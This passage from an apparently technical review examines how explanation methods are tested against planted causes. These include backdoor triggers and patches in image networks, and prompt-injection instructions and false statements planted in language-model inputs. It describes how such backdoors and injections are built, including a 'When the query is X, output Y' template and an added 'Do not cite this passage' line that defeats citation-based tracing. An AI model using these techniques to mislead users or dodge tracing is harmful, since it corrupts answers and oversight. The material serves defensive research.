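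Many of the discovered patterns may also have nothing to do with the backdoor. Universal adversarial patches exist for ordinary networks too, and Ya and colleagues concede that it may be impossible to tell them from triggers. Running the same search on a network without a backdoor would show how many such patterns to expect. LIME's drop in rank may also have a simpler explanation. A white square on a small photograph probably forms its own segment, so LIME can outline it exactly, but a pattern found by optimisation may have no clear outline.

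### Training against rival triggers

As a remedy, Ya and colleagues propose a *generalisation-limited backdoor watermark*. During training, a program repeatedly searches for the most effective rival trigger, then adjusts the network's weights θ to minimise the total loss, so that the network learns to ignore that trigger. This is a min-max problem, in which the search is the inner step and the weight adjustment is the outer step.

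The search looks for a mask m′ and pattern v′ that minimise

L( f(x ⊙ (1 − m′) + v′ ⊙ m′), t ) + μ · |m′|, subject to |m′ ∩ m| ≤ τ · |m|

Here f is the network, L the cross-entropy, averaged over the training images, and |m′| the size of the rival's mask. The first term rewards rivals that produce the target class, and the second rewards small ones. The constraint keeps the rival away from the planted trigger. The program discards a candidate and tries again if it is too weak or overlaps the planted trigger too much, and it adjusts μ if the candidate has the wrong size. The network then takes training steps that reduce

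L( f(x), y ) + λ₃ · L( f(x with the planted trigger), t ) + λ₄ · L( f(x with the rival), y )

where y is the correct label. The three terms teach the network to classify clean images correctly, to give the target class for the planted trigger, and to give the correct class when it sees the rival. Both weights were 1.

The table compares ordinary backdoor training with this version. Rival triggers come from Neural Cleanse, and "close" means they pass the overlap thresholds of 0.3 and 0.18.

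| Data and training | Clean accuracy | Planted trigger works | Effective triggers found in 1,000 runs | Share of these close to the planted one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 91.7% | 97.4% | 1,000 | 42% |
| CIFAR-10, generalisation-limited | 78.3% | 93.7% | 63 | 100% |
| GTSRB, ordinary | 97.6% | 94.5% | 1,000 | 87% |
| GTSRB, generalisation-limited | 93.9% | 90.2% | 428 | 100% |

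The improvement is probably smaller than it looks, because the searches used different settings. The penalty on a trigger's size was more than 1,000 times as strong for the new models as for the ordinary ones. Ya and colleagues say they chose the settings that worked best for each model. But a strong penalty favours compact patterns like the planted square, so some of the improvement may come from the search rather than the training.

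The method also doesn't address the group's own example of how the answer key can go wrong, a network that has learned only part of the trigger. The group set τ to 0.05, and the planted trigger has nine pixels, so a rival must overlap it by less than half a pixel. A fragment of the planted trigger can therefore never count as a rival, and the training does nothing to stop the network from responding to such a fragment. A direct check would be to stamp parts of the trigger on clean images and count how often each part produces the target class.

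Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 13 percentage points. The researchers accept this because they use the models only to test explanations. That is a fair defence of using the triggers as known causes, but the lower accuracy makes the tested model even less like the one whose explanations a user wants to trust.

The ranking hardly changed under the new test. LIME, occlusion and feature ablation came first, second and third on both collections, as they had with ordinary backdoors and corrected scoring. Ten people who graded heat maps for ten traffic signs produced the same ranking as the new test, though they may just have looked for the white square. In these experiments, the scoring had a far greater effect on which method won than trigger generalisation did, though generalisation is still a reasonable worry.

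### BackX and its four criteria

Yang and colleagues built their benchmark, BackX, around four requirements for any test of explanations:

- *Functional mapping invariance*: the test must not change the model it is explaining.
- *Input distribution invariance*: the test images must resemble the images the model was trained on.
- *Attribution verifiability*: there must be a known correct answer.
- *Metric sensitivity*: the score must change when the explanation changes.

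Tests that blank out pixels violate the requirement that inputs stay within the training distribution. Retraining the network on the blanked images fixes this but changes the model. Human outlines of objects provide only partial ground truth. Yang and colleagues give BackX 3.5 points out of 4, more than any rival. BackX uses the same backdoored model throughout, but planting the backdoor requires retraining the original network. Someone who cares about the original network could therefore object that BackX also changes the model.

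The group criticises Lin's test for not guaranteeing that the trigger alone changes the prediction. Its own visible trigger is a half-transparent watermark, which hides less of the evidence for the source class than an opaque square would. Inside the mask, each pixel becomes α · v + (1 − α) · x, with α at 0.5 in the main experiments. The watermark covers different content in each training image, which should teach the network to respond to the watermark rather than to what lies beneath it. The trigger succeeds on up to 100 per cent of images, which shows that the whole watermark is sufficient but not that the network needs every part of it.

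BackX also uses invisible triggers, which a program generates separately for each image. Ya and colleagues reject such triggers for testing explanations because most of them spread over the whole picture, leaving no particular region for a heat map to highlight. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by relying on recovery scores for the invisible triggers. These scores measure whether restoring the pixels a method scores highest undoes the attack, but not whether the method highlighted the right place.

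The benchmark covers nine methods in three families, tested on ResNet-18 networks:

| Family | Methods | Result with visible triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Based on late-layer activations | Grad-CAM, FullGrad | Generally the weakest |
| Based on gradients at the pixels | Plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Guided Grad-CAM | Best on CIFAR-10 |
| Based on integration along a path | Integrated gradients, IG-Uniform, AGI, LPI | Best on GTSRB and the most stable across datasets |

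Yang and colleagues publish curves instead of a single numbered ranking. SmoothGrad and AGI were best at locating the important pixels. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an image, and AGI integrates from adversarial examples instead of a black image. AGI's results are less stable, however, because it picks the classes for its adversarial examples at random. Guided Grad-CAM did much better than Grad-CAM.

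With invisible triggers, the gap between the families narrowed. The fine-grained methods did very well, but Grad-CAM and FullGrad were competitive, even though their maps are too coarse to follow such a trigger. The group attributes this to the weakness of the triggers, which stop working easily. A recovery test is little use for judging an explanation if almost any restoration succeeds. With both kinds of trigger, all the methods were better at lowering the target class's logit than at restoring the source class's.

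More visible triggers were not easier to locate. The researchers suggest that a clear pattern is easy to learn, so the network needs only small adjustments to respond to it. The share of training images that carried the trigger also made little difference.

### The methods that BackX leaves out

BackX excludes occlusion, LIME, SHAP and MASK, which all work by covering or changing parts of the input. Yang and colleagues say that earlier papers found such methods unreliable and that the methods need a lot of computation. They also exclude layer-wise relevance propagation and a related method, DeepLIFT, for violating axioms such as completeness.

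Computing time is a real concern for large images. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, feature ablation took more than 75 seconds to explain one VGG16 prediction. Computing time is a weaker reason on CIFAR-10, where the images are only 32 pixels wide. A benchmark is also supposed to test whether a method is reliable. Satisfying an axiom doesn't establish reliability, since a map can satisfy completeness and still miss half of a patch.

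Leaving out LIME and occlusion affects BackX's conclusions, because Ya and colleagues ranked them first and second on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, also with ResNet-18 networks. BackX can help a user choose among its nine methods, but it can't show whether the best of them is better than occlusion, which slides a grey square across the image.

### Twelve backdoors and an edge detector

The strongest evidence for occlusion comes from *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), in which Casper, Li and colleagues planted 12 backdoors in an ImageNet network. Four were patches, such as a smiley face that made the network label images "bullfrog". Four were styles, such as a jellybean texture applied to the whole image. The last four were natural objects. For example, the group relabelled training photographs that happened to contain a fork as "cicada". The patches worked on 92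 to 98 per cent of test images, but the natural objects worked on only 31 to 43 per cent. Accuracy on clean images fell by 2.9 percentage points.

Casper and colleagues used only the patches to test heat maps. The patches measured 64 by 64 pixels in images 224 pixels wide, the same size as Subramanya's adversarial patches, and appeared at random places on one training image in 3,000. The researchers varied the patches' colours, added noise and blurred the edges so that the network couldn't just learn to react to the sharp border of a pasted square. This precaution would also have helped with Lin's grey squares.

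The group ran 16 explanation tools from Captum, a widely used software library, on a ResNet-50 and a VGG19, with 100 triggered images for each model. It scored each heat map by its correlation with the mask, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random map. As a control, it also scored the output of a simple edge detector, which Adebayo's group had used for the same purpose.

Occlusion was the only tool that consistently beat the edge detector. Plain gradients, feature ablation, LIME and two related tools beat it on average, but by modest margins. The other ten didn't. Five of the six tools that cover or alter parts of the input did better than the edge detector, but only one of the ten based on gradients did.

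The scoring method may have contributed to this split. If a map gives large positive values to half of a patch's pixels and equally large negative values to the other half, it marks the patch clearly, but its correlation with the mask is about zero. Captum's plain-gradient tool takes absolute values by default, while integrated gradients and several others keep the signs. This difference could explain why plain gradients did better than methods designed to improve on them. Repeating the comparison with absolute values for every tool would show whether it does.

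Casper and colleagues note that occlusion has trouble with very small features, very large ones, and sets of features that act together. They also point out that a network usually learns a planted trigger very strongly, so finding one may be much easier than finding a real fault. Planted triggers therefore test a method under favourable conditions, and a method that finds them may still miss the subtler associations a network picks up by itself.

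A heat map can only expose a trigger that is present in the image. The main part of the study therefore tests tools meant to reconstruct a trigger from the network alone. The researchers showed the reconstructions to 1,000 people and asked them to pick the true trigger from eight options. With reconstructions from the best single tool, people were right 47 per cent of the time on average, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing.

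### When the trigger is present but does nothing

Most backdoor tests count an explanation method as correct if it marks the trigger, even if the method is reacting to the trigger's appearance rather than its effect. *Xplain* (Kumari, Pegoraro and colleagues, 2024) checks for this by moving the trigger to a place where it no longer changes the prediction, or by training the network on several patches that change the prediction only in certain combinations. A good explanation should then stop treating the trigger as important. The paper reports that integrated gradients and three of its variants still mark a moved trigger, while the paper's own variant, which adds noise and a second baseline along the path, does not.

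This control is useful, but a moved trigger, like a failed attack, may still raise the target class's logit. If it does, a heat map for that class should mark the trigger. The tester therefore has to measure the logit with and without the moved trigger before calling the map wrong.

Kumari and colleagues give an example in which a trigger changes the network's label from "tree" to "forest" when placed in the top-right corner, but not in the bottom-right. They argue that the trigger's links to the tree's pixels are part of the cause, and that an explanation should show them. But the network may just have learned where the trigger normally appears. If a backdoor works on almost any photograph, it can't depend much on the pixels of one particular tree. Keeping the trigger in its corner and changing the photograph would show which account is right.

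### Backdoors in newer systems

By 2026, researchers were scoring explanations against triggers in software agents that read a computer's screen and click on it. *IDEA* (2026) describes a defence that raises an alarm when one region of the screen seems to dominate the agent's decision, and marks that region. Where the alarm was correct, the centre of the marked region fell inside the trigger in 86 per cent of cases for patches and 99 per cent for fake pop-up windows. The marked region matched the trigger's full area much less well, with an average intersection over union of 0.55 for patches and 0.16 for pop-ups. No pop-up reached 0.5.

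*IDEA* describes its mark as a pointer for the operator, not an outline of the trigger. That may be enough for someone deciding whether to stop the agent, but not for a program that has to erase the trigger. For one kind of typed-text trigger, the centre of the mark fell inside the trigger only 49 per cent of the time. Another kind covered the entire screen, so any mark would hit it.

Other researchers use backdoors to test training-data attribution, a different sort of explanation that aims to identify which training examples led to an output. The correct answer is then the list of altered examples instead of a region of the input. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) stamps a 3 by 3 pattern, different for each class, on 50 CIFAR-10 images per class and labels each image as the next class. When a new image with one of these patterns triggers a mistake, an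 attribution method should retrieve the altered examples that caused it. The paper's own method did so almost perfectly.

*Daunce* (2025) applies the idea to language models, including the commercial models GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4o mini. For randomly chosen queries that triggered the planted behaviour, the examples it ranked as most influential consistently included altered ones.

A harder version of the test produced much weaker results. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) plants backdoors that work only under certain conditions and adds harmless triggers to the training data as a control. Several established methods had an area under the ROC curve between 0.43 and 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. The harmless triggers serve a similar purpose to Kumari's moved ones, since a method that only looks for unusual patterns would also retrieve the examples that contain them.

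Redundancy complicates this answer key too. If 50 altered examples all train the same association into the model, removing any one of them would probably leave the backdoor intact, so none passes the but-for test alone. The tester has to treat them as a group, as with the pixels of a patch.

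## Planted text in a language model's input

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each choice can depend on anything in its input, which is often very long. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a collection of documents for passages related to the user's question and gives them to the model along with the question. If the answer is wrong, the user may want to know which passage caused it. Context attribution methods try to identify it by scoring each passage. Researchers can test these methods the same way they test heat maps, by planting a passage that changes the answer and checking whether the method marks it.

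### Hidden instructions and false statements

Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, planted two kinds of text. The first was a hidden instruction, an attack known as prompt injection. They took 100 documents from each of three collections, whose average document lengths range from 10,600 to 18,400 words, and paired each document with a question. They then inserted an instruction of the form "When the query is X, output Y", where Y was a wrong answer, at five random places in the document. They split the document into 100-word passages and counted a passage as planted if it contained any part of the instruction.

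The second kind was a false statement. For each question, the group took a database of millions of texts, added five that supported a wrong answer, and then retrieved the 50 texts most relevant to the question. Any one of the five added texts was generally enough to produce the wrong answer.

Each attribution method had to mark five passages, and precision and recall here count passages instead of pixels. The reported scores imply that the five copies of the instruction touched about six passages, because some copies crossed a boundary between passages. Even a perfect method could therefore only reach a recall of about 0.82.

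### From pixels to passages

Most explanation methods for images have a version for text. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, so a program can compute the gradient of the answer's probability with respect to those numbers and add up the absolute values over a passage. But the gradient describes the effect of a tiny change to the numbers, which usually doesn't correspond to swapping one word for another.

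Attention weights show how much each token of the answer attends to each token of the input. A simple method scores a passage by averaging these weights over it. The score depends on the answer because it starts from the answer's tokens, whereas attention rollout for images gives the same map for every class.

Other methods change the input. Let v(R) be the probability that the model gives to its original answer when the input contains only the set of passages R. Leave-one-out deletion, the equivalent of occlusion, scores passage i by

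v(all passages) − v(all passages except i)

Deleting a passage leaves ordinary text, which is less unnatural than a photograph with a grey square in it. A simpler method shows the model each passage i alone and uses v({i}) as its score. The Shapley value of passage i is the average increase in v when that passage is added, taken over every order in which the passages can be added one at a time. Fifty passages have too many orders to try them all, so programs use a random sample. ContextCite is a version of LIME that hides passages instead of image segments.

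### Two passages that make the same claim

Suppose a user asks when a bridge opened, and two planted passages, A and B, both give the year as 1932 instead of 1936. The model answers "1932" if its input contains either passage and "1936" if it contains neither. For the answer "1932", v is therefore 0 with neither passage and 1 with A, B, or both.

Leave-one-out gives A a score of 1 − 1 = 0, because B still produces the wrong answer when A is removed. B scores 0 for the same reason. The Shapley value averages A's contribution over the two orders in which A and B can be added. A raises v from 0 to 1 if it is added first and adds nothing if it is added second, so its Shapley value is (1 + 0) / 2 = 1/2. B gets the same value.

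The scores differ when an attack needs two passages together. In a TracLLM experiment, one passage gave Bob's favourite phrase as "No idea", and another contained an instruction to output Bob's favourite phrase.

| Score for each planted passage | Either is enough | Both are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 1 |
| Passage alone | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The Shapley value finds the planted passages in both cases but doesn't distinguish between the cases. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) makes the same calculation for two identical models and treats the result as a fault, because the Shapley value gives credit to a model that could be removed without loss. That objection is fair if the aim is to identify what is dispensable. But a score of one half is much more useful than zero to an investigator who wants to find everything an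 attacker planted.

Attention weight is also split between A and B. The weights in each attention unit add up to one, so if a token in A has a strength of 8 and all other tokens total 2, A's token gets 80 per cent. Adding an equally strong token in B cuts this to 8/18, or 44 per cent. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *AttnTrace*, call this dispersion and reduce it by computing attention on 30 random selections, each containing 40 per cent of the passages, so about 60 per cent of the selections that include A leave out B. Their method also averages only the five highest-weighted tokens in each passage, because the other weights are mostly noise.

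### Precision and recall

The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. The instructions were in documents from MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining several facts. The false statements were in passages retrieved for Natural Questions (NQ). Precision and recall were equal on NQ. The chance levels are calculated from the number of passages.

| Method | Instructions, precision | Instructions, recall | False statements, both scores | Seconds per answer, instructions |
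|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance level | about 0.05 | about 0.04 | 0.10 | – |
| Gradients | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 9 |
| Average attention | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 2 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 192 |
| Passage alone | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 4 |
| Shapley, sampled | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 456 |
| ContextCite | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 411 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 404 |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 22 |

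Gradients did no better than chance on either task. Leave-one-out also did poorly, as expected from the example with A and B, because the attacker had planted the same claim five times. These figures don't show how leave-one-out would do against a single planted passage.

The Shapley result reflects the sampling more than the Shapley value itself. For the instructions, the group used only five random orders. If any one of five copies is enough, only the first copy in each order gets credit, so a given copy has a (4/5)⁵, or 33 per cent, chance of getting no credit in any of the five orders. That would limit precision to about 0.67 plus a few lucky guesses, very close to the observed 0.68. With 20 orders, precision rose to 0.95, but each answer took about half an hour.

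TracLLM saves time by scoring groups of passages, keeping the highest-scoring groups, splitting them in half and repeating until each group contains one passage. It also runs three scoring methods and keeps each passage's highest score. Wang and colleagues prove that TracLLM finds all the planted passages if any one of them is enough for the attack to succeed, or if all of them are necessary. The proof assumes that TracLLM uses exact Shapley values and may mark at least as many passages as were planted. Real attacks may need more than one of the planted passages but not all of them, which the proof doesn't cover.

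Showing the model one passage at a time worked as well as TracLLM for finding the planted instructions and took about a hundredth of the time. But it failed when the attack needed two passages together. With GPT-4o-mini and the instruction about Bob's favourite phrase, its recall was 0.14, compared with 0.95 for TracLLM.

Researchers have since applied the test to agents, which use a model to carry out tasks with software tools. In an agent, the planted instruction may be in the result of a much earlier step. *AgentTracer* (2026) describes a method that found the entry point in 94 of 100 attacks. Two general-purpose agents, Codex and OpenClaw, found it in 70 and 69 when asked to trace the attacks directly.

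### Removing the marked passages

A tester can also delete the marked passages and ask the question again. The next table shows how often the model gave the attacker's answer when each question had three planted texts and TracLLM marked five passages for removal.

| Collection and attack | Nothing planted | Planted text present | Marked passages removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue, instructions | 0% | 77% | 3% |
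| NarrativeQA, instructions | 0% | 96% | 2% |
| QMSum, instructions | 0% | 88% | 0% |
| NQ, false statements | 5% | 50% | 7% |
| HotpotQA, false statements | 17% | 68% | 19% |
| MS-MARCO, false statements | 9% | 39% | 16% |

The last column needs to be compared with the first. On HotpotQA, a rate of 19 per cent after removal is almost complete recovery, because the model gave the attacker's answer to 17 per cent of the questions even without planted text. On MS-MARCO, some of the attack's effect remained after removal.

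This check is less exact than putting clean pixels back. Like the recovery score in BackX, it counts any answer other than the attacker's as a success. Deleting a 100-word passage also removes the genuine text around the instruction. If a planted text ranks among the 50 search results, it displaces a genuine one, and deletion doesn't bring that one back. A tester who kept the clean input could also run the model on it and compare the answer with the one given after deletion.

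AttnTrace gave similar results on twelve models. Removing the passages it marked lowered the success rate of hidden instructions to 3 per cent or less on every model. On GPT-5, the rate fell from 60 per cent to zero. Outsiders can't see GPT-5's attention weights, so Wang and colleagues used those of Llama-3.1-8B. Precision and recall were 0.68 and 0.92 for GPT-5's answers, and 0.69 and 0.93 for Llama's own. The planted text may have misled both models in the same way. Still, the result shows that a method can find the cause of an answer without examining the model that gave it.

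### What the model learned in training

A language model can often answer a question without any supplied passages, whereas an image classifier can correctly recognise a dog only if the photograph contains one. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Attribution Blind Spot* that an answer may agree with a supplied document and still come entirely from the model's training.

A model can also get the answer from its training, which deleting passages does not remove. If the model in the bridge example had already learned "1932", v would be 1 even with no passages, and the Shapley values of A and B would both fall from one half to zero. Tests with planted text mostly avoid this problem by using wrong answers that the model would not give without that text.

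In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) trained three open models further on a collection of texts about cybersecurity. They then asked 1,987 questions, each with three passages from that collection and three from a collection not used in this training. Four attribution methods, including TracLLM and ContextCite, ranked the passages before and after the extra training. The agreement between the two rankings was only 0.34 to 0.56 on a scale where 1 means identical, and two random orders of six passages would score just over 0.3. Even the best method's scores distinguished the two kinds of passage correctly only 52 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50.

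Trinh and colleagues call such attributions unfaithful because they hold that a passage that supports the answer should keep its score whatever the model has learned. But if the model gives the same answer without the passage, the passage isn't a but-for cause, and a low score is correct. A reader may still wrongly take the low score to mean that the passage is irrelevant. Some of the disagreement may also come from other effects of the extra training. Training a model further on unrelated text would help to measure those effects.

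Looking at the one word in dispute instead of at whole passages may make it easier to tell whether an answer came from the supplied text or from the model's memory. *Cited but Unused* (2026) compares the model's predictions for that word with and without the text. This comparison separated the two kinds of answer with an area under the ROC curve of 0.877, while measures taken only with the text present were no better than chance on five of six models.

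### Answers that vary between runs

Many systems choose each token partly at random, so the same input can produce different answers, and a changed answer after a deletion is only weak evidence that the deleted passage mattered. The TracLLM and AttnTrace experiments avoid most of this randomness by always, or almost always, choosing the most likely token. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) computes its scores from the model's probabilities for the tokens of the original answer, so scoring doesn't require sampling new answers. The removal check still needs a new answer, so a tester should also rerun the unchanged input several times to see how often the answer changes without a deletion.

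The opposite mistake is to credit the planted text when the model is repeating its own words. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) re-examines a test that plants four words in a passage and checks whether they appear in the model's new answer. With nothing planted, the four words still appeared in 60 to 74 per cent of answers, because the model had originally written them.

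### Planted text that stands out

An instruction in the middle of a story is as easy to spot as a garish square in a photograph. It also contains the wrong answer word for word, so a method could find it without using any information about the model. Wang and colleagues used a separate program to rank passages by how similar their meaning was to the answer. This reached a precision of 0.72 and a recall of 0.61 on MuSiQue, about the same as ContextCite and slightly better than Shapley values from five orders. Attribution methods should have to beat this baseline, just as heat maps should have to beat an edge detector.

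*PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) deliberately uses the style of the planted text. It looks for wording that resembles an instruction and for text that doesn't fit what follows it, without running the model under attack. On seven kinds of attack, the text it picked out had an overlap score of 0.94 to 0.98 with the planted text, based on the longest sequence of words the two had in common. Methods based on deletion and Shapley values scored below 0.5 on six of the seven.

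That comparison is somewhat unfair to the attribution methods. It seems to include attacks that the model didn't follow, and Jia and colleagues acknowledge that attribution scores are less informative in those cases. The answer key also covers all of the planted text, although part of it may be enough for the attack to work. In one set of tests with agents, PromptLocate found only 73 per cent of the planted words, but removing them cut the attack's success rate from 92 to 5 per cent. A detector of instructions also has little to detect when the attacker plants a false statement with no instruction in it.

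Even a method that reruns the model can get a score based on wording. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) masks passages, then sentences, then phrases, and narrows the result to as few as four characters whose removal weakens the error. But it computes its overlap scores from a different stretch of text, which its program picks mainly by searching for the words of the wrong answer.

Asking the model to cite its sources is the easiest explanation method to defeat, because the attacker can do it in plain English. GPT-4o cited the false statements on NQ with a precision of 0.88, but this fell to 0.50 when the attacker added "Do not cite this passage" to each one. The added sentence serves the same purpose as a concealed patch but requires no optimisation.

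A tester could check whether a method marks a planted instruction for its effect or its style by adding a second instruction, in the same wording, that applies to a different question. This second instruction would be like the harmless triggers in the backdoor tests. If it has no effect on the answer, a method that traces causes should not mark it.

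## Whether scores on planted causes predict performance on natural ones

People mostly use heat maps to look for causes that nobody planted. For example, a network trained to detect hip fractures may rely on the type of X-ray scanner. Patches and triggers stand in for causes like this, so they are useful as a test only if methods that find planted causes also tend to find natural ones.

### What a fail and a pass prove

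Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, express the logic of such tests formally. Let F be the set of networks that an explanation method is supposed to work on, and let M(f) measure how well its maps match the true causes in network f. The method is faithful on F, at a threshold γ, if

M(f) ≥ γ for every f in F

One network with a score below γ refutes this claim, but a good score on one network proves nothing about the rest.

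The same is true of images. Grad-CAM completely missed the ordinary "bus" patch on GAIN, which refutes the claim that it always marks the cause. The dispute over concealed patches doesn't affect this result.

A method may fail because of its settings. Zhang and colleagues tested methods on a network whose workings they knew exactly. Integrated gradients and occlusion passed at a threshold of 0.5 when the baseline was the images' true background colour, a very dark grey, but both failed when it was black. LIME passed with one image-segmentation program and failed with another.

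Passing a test on patches is weaker evidence because patches are an unusual sample of causes. They are small, compact and unlike their surroundings. They are also strong, since the standard recipe discards any attack that doesn't change the prediction. But a classifier that recognises cows by the grass relies on something spread over much of the photograph, and other natural causes may shift a probability by only a few percentage points. Testing more patches gives a more precise score, but the sample is still unrepresentative.

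### Marking a patch because it looks unusual

An explanation method could pass the test by marking any texture that is rare in photographs, whether or not it affects the prediction. Three controls can show whether a method does this.

The most direct control is an ineffective patch that looks similar, such as one optimised against a different network. If a heat map puts 76 per cent of its score on the real patch and 70 per cent on the ineffective one, most of its apparent success comes from the patch's appearance. As with a moved trigger, the tester has to check that the ineffective patch barely changes the target logit.

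The tester can also compute a heat map of the same image for an unrelated class, such as "teapot". If the patch stands out just as much in that map, the method probably isn't tracing what caused "soccer ball". But the patch may have lowered the "teapot" logit, and a map of absolute gradients would then correctly mark it. Restoring the clean pixels and measuring that logit again would show whether the patch had lowered it.

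An edge detector is the easiest control to run, and most of the tools Casper's group tried on planted triggers failed to beat it. It is easier to beat when the attack is faint noise, because such noise adds few edges.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues ran an experiment that works like the first control in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, and added a tag to every training image of one class. In the hand X-rays, for instance, they put a hospital's initials on the images of children who had not reached puberty. They called a network "spurious" if it predicted that class more than 85 per cent of the time when the tag was added to other images, and "normal" if it did so less than 10 per cent of the time.

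The researchers then made explanation maps of tagged images for both kinds of network and compared them with an ideal map that marked only the tag. The table gives the structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for random ones.

| Method | Hands, tag used | Hands, tag ignored | Knees, tag used | Knees, tag ignored | Dogs, tag used | Dogs, tag ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
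| Plain gradients | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps were often nearly as close to the ideal when the network ignored the tag as when it used it. On the dog photographs, plain gradients scored higher for the network that ignored the tag. Guided backpropagation scored highest both for networks that used the tag and for those that ignored it. If we rank the methods by the difference between the two scores, integrated gradients narrowly beats guided backpropagation on the hand X-rays.

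These figures may overstate the false alarms. The ideal map is blank outside the tag, and structural similarity counts two blank areas as a perfect match, so a mostly blank map could score well without marking the tag. A "normal" network may also respond slightly to the tag. Still, a tester who saw only the "tag used" columns would greatly overestimate how well these methods identify causes.

### Rules that involve several objects

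Other tests with known answers don't need an attack. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* introduces one called SMERF, which trains networks on synthetic images labelled by a known rule. Each image is 64 pixels wide, with a black background, and can contain any combination of a white letter (A or B), a large box and a small box, giving twelve possibilities.

Two of the seven rules depend on a single object, such as "label 1 if the large box is present", and the other five involve several. Under one of those five, the small box determines the label if the large box is present, and otherwise the letter does. To check that each network had learned its rule, the researchers tested it on new images of every combination the rule covered. Accuracy was at least 90 per cent on each combination and usually close to 100.

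They scored heat maps mainly by the energy ratio for the relevant objects and counted anything above 0.5 as a success. With the two simple rules, most methods passed on average, including Grad-CAM and integrated gradients, but plain gradients, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation did not. With the five complex rules, every method's average fell. Integrated gradients and the related methods DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation narrowly stayed above 0.5, while Grad-CAM dropped further. Scores also fell when an image contained more irrelevant objects, even if the rule stayed the same.

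The worst results are convincing. Under the rule described above, 13 of 15 methods and variants did worst on images with the large box, the letter B and no small box. These images are labelled 0 because they have the large box without the small one. Removing the large box would change the label to 1, yet most of the maps gave more weight to the letter, whose removal would change nothing.

Some of the other answers are more doubtful. If the letter is A instead of B, the label is still 0, and it stays 0 if either the box or the letter is removed. Neither is a but-for cause, yet only the box counts as correct in the answer key. Cases like this may explain part of the fall in scores on complex rules.

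The black background also helped integrated gradients and similar methods, which assign no importance to black pixels. When the researchers replaced the background with photographs of baseball stadiums, every method's worst-case score fell well below 0.5, even with the simple rules. They describe SMERF's scores as roughly an optimistic upper bound on performance in more complicated settings.

An adversarial patch resembles SMERF's simple rules, because one region determines the prediction. Grad-CAM's good results on patches are therefore consistent with its results on SMERF, but we can't infer from them how it would do if the cause were a combination of objects.

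### Regions that cannot affect the output

Rao and colleagues made sure that some parts of an image could not be the cause of the network's output. They arranged four photographs in a grid, passed each through the network's convolutional layers separately, and gave each its own final classifier, so the output for the top-left photograph couldn't depend on the other three. They put another photograph of the same class in the bottom-right corner. Much like an ineffective patch, it looks like evidence for the class but doesn't affect the top-left output.

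Grad-CAM marked this second photograph. The gradient methods, including plain gradients, put almost all of their score in the correct photograph. But when the same researchers used an ordinary grid, in which every photograph could affect the output, pixel-level gradient maps were hardly better than chance.

The gradient methods got near-perfect results because a pixel that can't affect an output has a gradient of exactly zero. Occlusion did well for a similar reason, since covering a disconnected photograph doesn't change the output. These results rule out the error of crediting pixels that have no effect, but they don't show that the methods can find the important pixels among those that do affect the output. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't be used to judge how a map distributes its score within the connected photograph.

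The ordinary grid has the opposite weakness. In one example, two of the photographs show different breeds of dog, and the map for one breed also marks the other dog. That map could be correct, because the network may be using the second dog's features.

### Networks built by hand

A synthetic dataset doesn't guarantee that a trained network uses the features its designer intended. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on images in which objects at the centre and at the edge were both meant to matter. The network reached 100 per cent accuracy on its training images using only the objects at the edge. *XAI-Units* (2025) argues that known answers from synthetic data are trustworthy only when the model is handcrafted too. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) uses a trained network. It places coloured shapes over busy cartoon backgrounds, which differ between training and testing, and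 considers it reasonable to assume that the network relies on the shapes.

A localised attack avoids this problem because, in an ordinary trained network, restoring the clean pixels proves that the attacked region caused the change in output. But it doesn't show how much each pixel contributed, whereas a network built by hand can show this.

In *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods*, Brandt, Raatjens and Gaydadjiev (2023) set every weight of a small convolutional network themselves. Its early layers detect tiny patterns, and its later layers combine them using logical AND, OR and NOT. One class, for example, requires exactly one of two patterns to be present. The researchers traced each class score back through the weights to find which pixels had contributed.

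Integrated gradients had an energy ratio of 0.93, compared with 0.85 for gradient times input, 0.54 for plain gradients, 0.15 for occlusion, 0.06 for LIME and 0.05 for Grad-CAM. The patch and trigger tests would lead us to expect almost the reverse order. One reason for the difference is that the correct pixels are few and scattered, which lowers the score of any method with coarse maps. Another is that the answer key multiplies the weights leading to a pixel by the pixel's value. This is close to gradient times input, so the key probably favours that method and integrated gradients.

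The network also exposed errors that don't depend on such conventions. When a pattern counted in only one position, Grad-CAM still marked it wherever it appeared, the same fault that Rao and colleagues found. When the network chose a class because certain patterns were missing, no method fully explained the choice.

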